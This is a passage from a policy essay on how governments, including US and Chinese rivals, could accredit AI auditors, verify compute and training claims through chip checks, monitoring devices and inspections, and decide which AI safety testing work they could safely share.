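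A club might also deepen the division between countries that test AI and countries that only use it. Its members could avoid this by admitting any institute that passes an assessment, much as the FDA recognised European medicine inspectors one authority at a time. Kenya would have an advantage as a member of the Network. Sierra Leone has signed the Paris Declaration, but would need money and trained staff before other countries could rely much on its results.

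Belfield goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together with companies. A joint project could have better security than private companies and might be more legitimate than a purely national one. But the governments would be testing a model they had paid for and hoped to use, so they would need outside auditors at least as much as OpenAI does.

### Accrediting private auditors

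Governments could instead leave audits to private firms and set up an international body to check the auditors. This would extend the proposed "auditor of auditors" beyond the United States. An auditor would prove its competence and independence once, and authorities in Berlin and Nairobi could then use its evidence while setting their own limits on risk. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If so, the auditors would have definite commitments to check.

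This design needs the least diplomacy, because private organisations could begin without a treaty. It would also have the least power, because an accreditor can expel a bad auditor but cannot make the Californian developer admit a good one. Governments would have to press developers to accept audits, perhaps by buying AI only from companies with an accredited audit.

In such a small field, the same few organisations might write the standards, sit on the accreditor's board and apply for its approval. High fees could exclude new auditors from poorer countries. Kenya's accreditation body, KENAS, could assess Kenyan auditors against the international standard if richer members helped pay for training and visits.

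An accreditor would probably be enough for hiring tools, where most of the danger comes from careless work or commercial pressure. It would also help with frontier models among allies. Rivals, though, would put little trust in an auditor's good reputation at home, and only inspections address the possibility that a whole government is cheating.

### What China has proposed

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, almost three years before the Call for Control, China supported discussion of an international AI institution within the UN. China is closer to the Call on this point than the United States is. But the Initiative also opposes exclusive groups and attempts to cut other countries off from the AI supply chain, so China would probably reject both a body open only to Western countries and an agency that let the United States decide who receives chips.

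Premier Li Qiang proposed China's own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and it was founded in Shanghai in July 2026. When China proposed it, officials emphasised cooperation on innovation and help for developing countries as well as governance. A Kenyan ministry that needs training and computing power might find that help more useful than a declaration about superintelligence. But American officials would probably distrust a safety test run from Shanghai as much as Chinese officials distrust CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek.

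The most detailed recent proposals come from the World Internet Conference. Its Chinese-led group recommends that countries "gradually explore mutual recognition of results" once they have experience of joint evaluations. It suggests starting with areas such as AI agents, fraud, cyber misuse, critical systems and biosecurity. The group also favours joint red-teaming under controlled conditions, and emergency exercises with agreed contacts and response deadlines.

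The group describes three levels of verification. In the first, an outsider reviews a company's safety commitments and compliance records. The second adds tests of how the model and the finished system behave. The third uses technical evidence, including hardware attestation (a chip's signed record of what it is running) and audits that protect private data. The group proposes only to "explore" this third level, which rivals would need most.

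These proposals are not an offer from the Chinese government. The group states that its conclusions do not represent any country's position. Its contributors included Western researchers as well as people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and one of its three leaders works at the University of Cambridge. The group also leaves out military AI. Still, its work is good evidence that joint testing and technical verification are acceptable subjects for discussion in Chinese policy circles.

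Direct talks between the American and Chinese governments have produced less detail. Officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries held further talks on AI in September 2026. Diplomats can use such meetings to set up an emergency contact or agree on what counts as an incident without opening any laboratories to inspection. But neither government has a reliable way to check whether the other is keeping the promise about nuclear weapons.

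### Why rivals need a different kind of proof

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without testing whether it can help design weapons. An accredited American auditor then reports that a Californian developer has complied. A German official would mainly ask whether the auditor was competent and had enough access. A Chinese official would also ask whether the US government had ordered the auditor to lie, whether the auditor had tested the real model, and whether a larger one was running elsewhere.

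Accreditation cannot settle these questions. Even the highest assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme is designed mainly to deal with a developer that cheats. A rival must also consider that the developer, the auditor and their government may be cheating together. China therefore needs evidence that it can check with its own people and equipment, and the United States needs to know that Chinese inspectors will not leave with the model's weights or details of weaknesses in American data centres.

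Nuclear inspectors have faced the same conflict between verification and secrecy. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began work on a device that could measure plutonium from weapons without revealing secret details of its shape or composition. Inspectors would see only whether the material met an agreed standard. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use. For AI, a similar device might report only whether a training run stayed below an agreed size limit.

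### How rivals could check each other

Records of computing use are the natural place to start. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that is supposed to be idle answers late, somebody may be using it for a secret training run. The auditor does not learn what the chip is calculating.

Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips idle but secretly uses 1% of them. If an inspector tests n chips at random, and every misused chip fails the test, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Testing 100 chips gives a 63% chance and testing 300 gives 95%. If the developer were misusing 10% of the chips, 29 tests would give a 95% chance.

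It is encouraging that the inspector needs to test only a small fraction of the chips, but the calculation covers only chips on the list. If the developer has another 20,000 in an unregistered building, even testing all 100,000 listed chips will not find them. This is why Belfield wants to track chips from the factory, although governments would still have to account for those sold before tracking began.

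The inspector also needs to know what the busy chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that developers save records of their training so that inspectors can check whether a stated program produced a particular model. An inspector could rerun a short, randomly chosen stretch of training. If the result differed from the record by more than the small variations that normally occur between computers, the record might be false. The rerun would have to take place in a facility that both sides trusted, to protect the code and data.

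Hardware attestation could replace some of these records, but each side would worry about who made the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials who suspect an American chip of spying are unlikely to accept its signature as proof, and American officials would have similar doubts about a chip from Huawei. Both sides would also have reason to doubt the attestations because researchers have easily defeated existing secure enclaves.

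The two sides could instead monitor the computers with separate attached devices, built from simpler parts that both had inspected. The host country might make 50 identical devices. The visiting inspectors would choose some at random to install and take others home to dismantle. A host that had tampered with many of them would run a high risk of discovery.

Several independent teams could then examine the same evidence. They might include one from the United States, one from China and one from a country that both accept, such as Singapore. Each would use its own software and write down its conclusion before seeing the others'. This protects against one dishonest or careless team, but not against a host that shows all three the same false records, so the teams also need to choose for themselves which machines to visit and whom to interview.

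| Method | What it could reveal | How a state might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of computing use | Unexplained work on declared chips | Use unregistered chips | Companies keep such records, but a rival cannot yet rely on them |
| Repeating part of a training run | A false account of how a model was made | Leave an entire run out of the records | Mostly research |
| Hardware attestation | Which program a chip is running | Tamper with the chip or its design | Available on some chips, but not secure enough against a state |
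| Separate monitoring devices | Activity that the records leave out | Bypass the device or build secret weaknesses into it | Needs development and hostile testing |
| Several independent teams | Mistakes or lies by one team | Give every team the same false evidence | Possible now if the host admits them |
| Inspections and interviews | Undeclared equipment or pressure on staff | Hide sites, delay visits or threaten witnesses | Familiar from arms control, but without agreed rules for AI |

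*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches that states could combine. One uses security features in chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were independent, a violation would escape all three 12.5% of the time. But a government that controls the chips, buildings and witnesses might defeat several methods at once, so the real chance of escape could be much higher.

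Baker and colleagues also warned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies. This is the strongest argument against an early treaty that depends on them. A weak system might reassure one side while the other cheated, or produce false alarms that made a crisis worse. Governments could still begin with narrower promises. Confirming that a declared data centre has not run an unusually large training job would be much easier than proving that a country has no dangerous model anywhere.

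Rival governments would also need to agree on what happens after an alarm, since a late answer from one chip could be due to a broken cable. Inspectors might first repeat the test, then ask for records, and visit the site only if the records didn't explain the delay. Without fixed deadlines for each step, a cheating government could prolong the discussion while it moved the equipment.

### Which testing work could rivals share?

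Some American officials may object that any joint safety work would help China improve its AI, and Chinese officials can make the same objection about the United States. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research on verification and the development of shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

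Verification research suits joint work because both sides have to understand a device before either can trust it. Chinese engineers are unlikely to accept a monitor they had no part in designing or attacking. Shared protocols are fairly safe because they describe how to carry out or report work, often without revealing what a particular model can do. For example, the two countries could agree to report how many test attempts they made and to have people check an AI judge's verdicts.

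The content of a test can be much more revealing, as with the American tests of Claude's nuclear knowledge. Methods for drawing out a model's full ability are also dangerous to share. If American testers shared a scaffold that doubled a model's success at hacking, it could help Chinese testers measure risk but also help a Chinese intelligence agency carry out attacks. Even from a bare score, a rival might learn which systems to target or how far behind it is.

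| Work | Main danger | A safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Report formats and definitions of incidents | Low, if the examples are invented or public | Publish them for every country to use |
| Devices and methods for verification | Designers may leave a secret way to defeat them | Build them openly and let both sides attack them |
| Tests of fraud or privacy in several languages | Some prompts could help criminals | Use simulated accounts and invented people |
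| Tests of hacking or biological weapons | Questions, methods and scores may all be useful to an attacker | Share the reporting rules and keep the tests separate |
| Shared testing software | A rival could insert malicious code | Let each side write its own version from a common specification |
| Studies of a closed model's internals | They may reveal the model's design or weaknesses | Practise on small models built for the purpose |

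Sceptics can still point out that regular meetings give spies new contacts, and that a government could use harmless cooperation to look responsible while continuing dangerous work elsewhere. Limiting the subjects and publishing most of the results would reduce the first risk. The second is a reason not to treat joint research as evidence of compliance. But if rivals don't develop verification until they trust each other, they may never have the tools to cooperate without trust.

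American and Chinese testers could begin by running the same tests separately and then comparing results, a kind of trial that would also suit the Network. If they used an open-weight model and fraud tests in English and Mandarin, neither side would have to share anything secret. In a second project, engineers from both countries could try to defeat the same monitoring device on a small group of computers that do no sensitive work. If they succeeded, both governments would know what to fix before either had to rely on the device.
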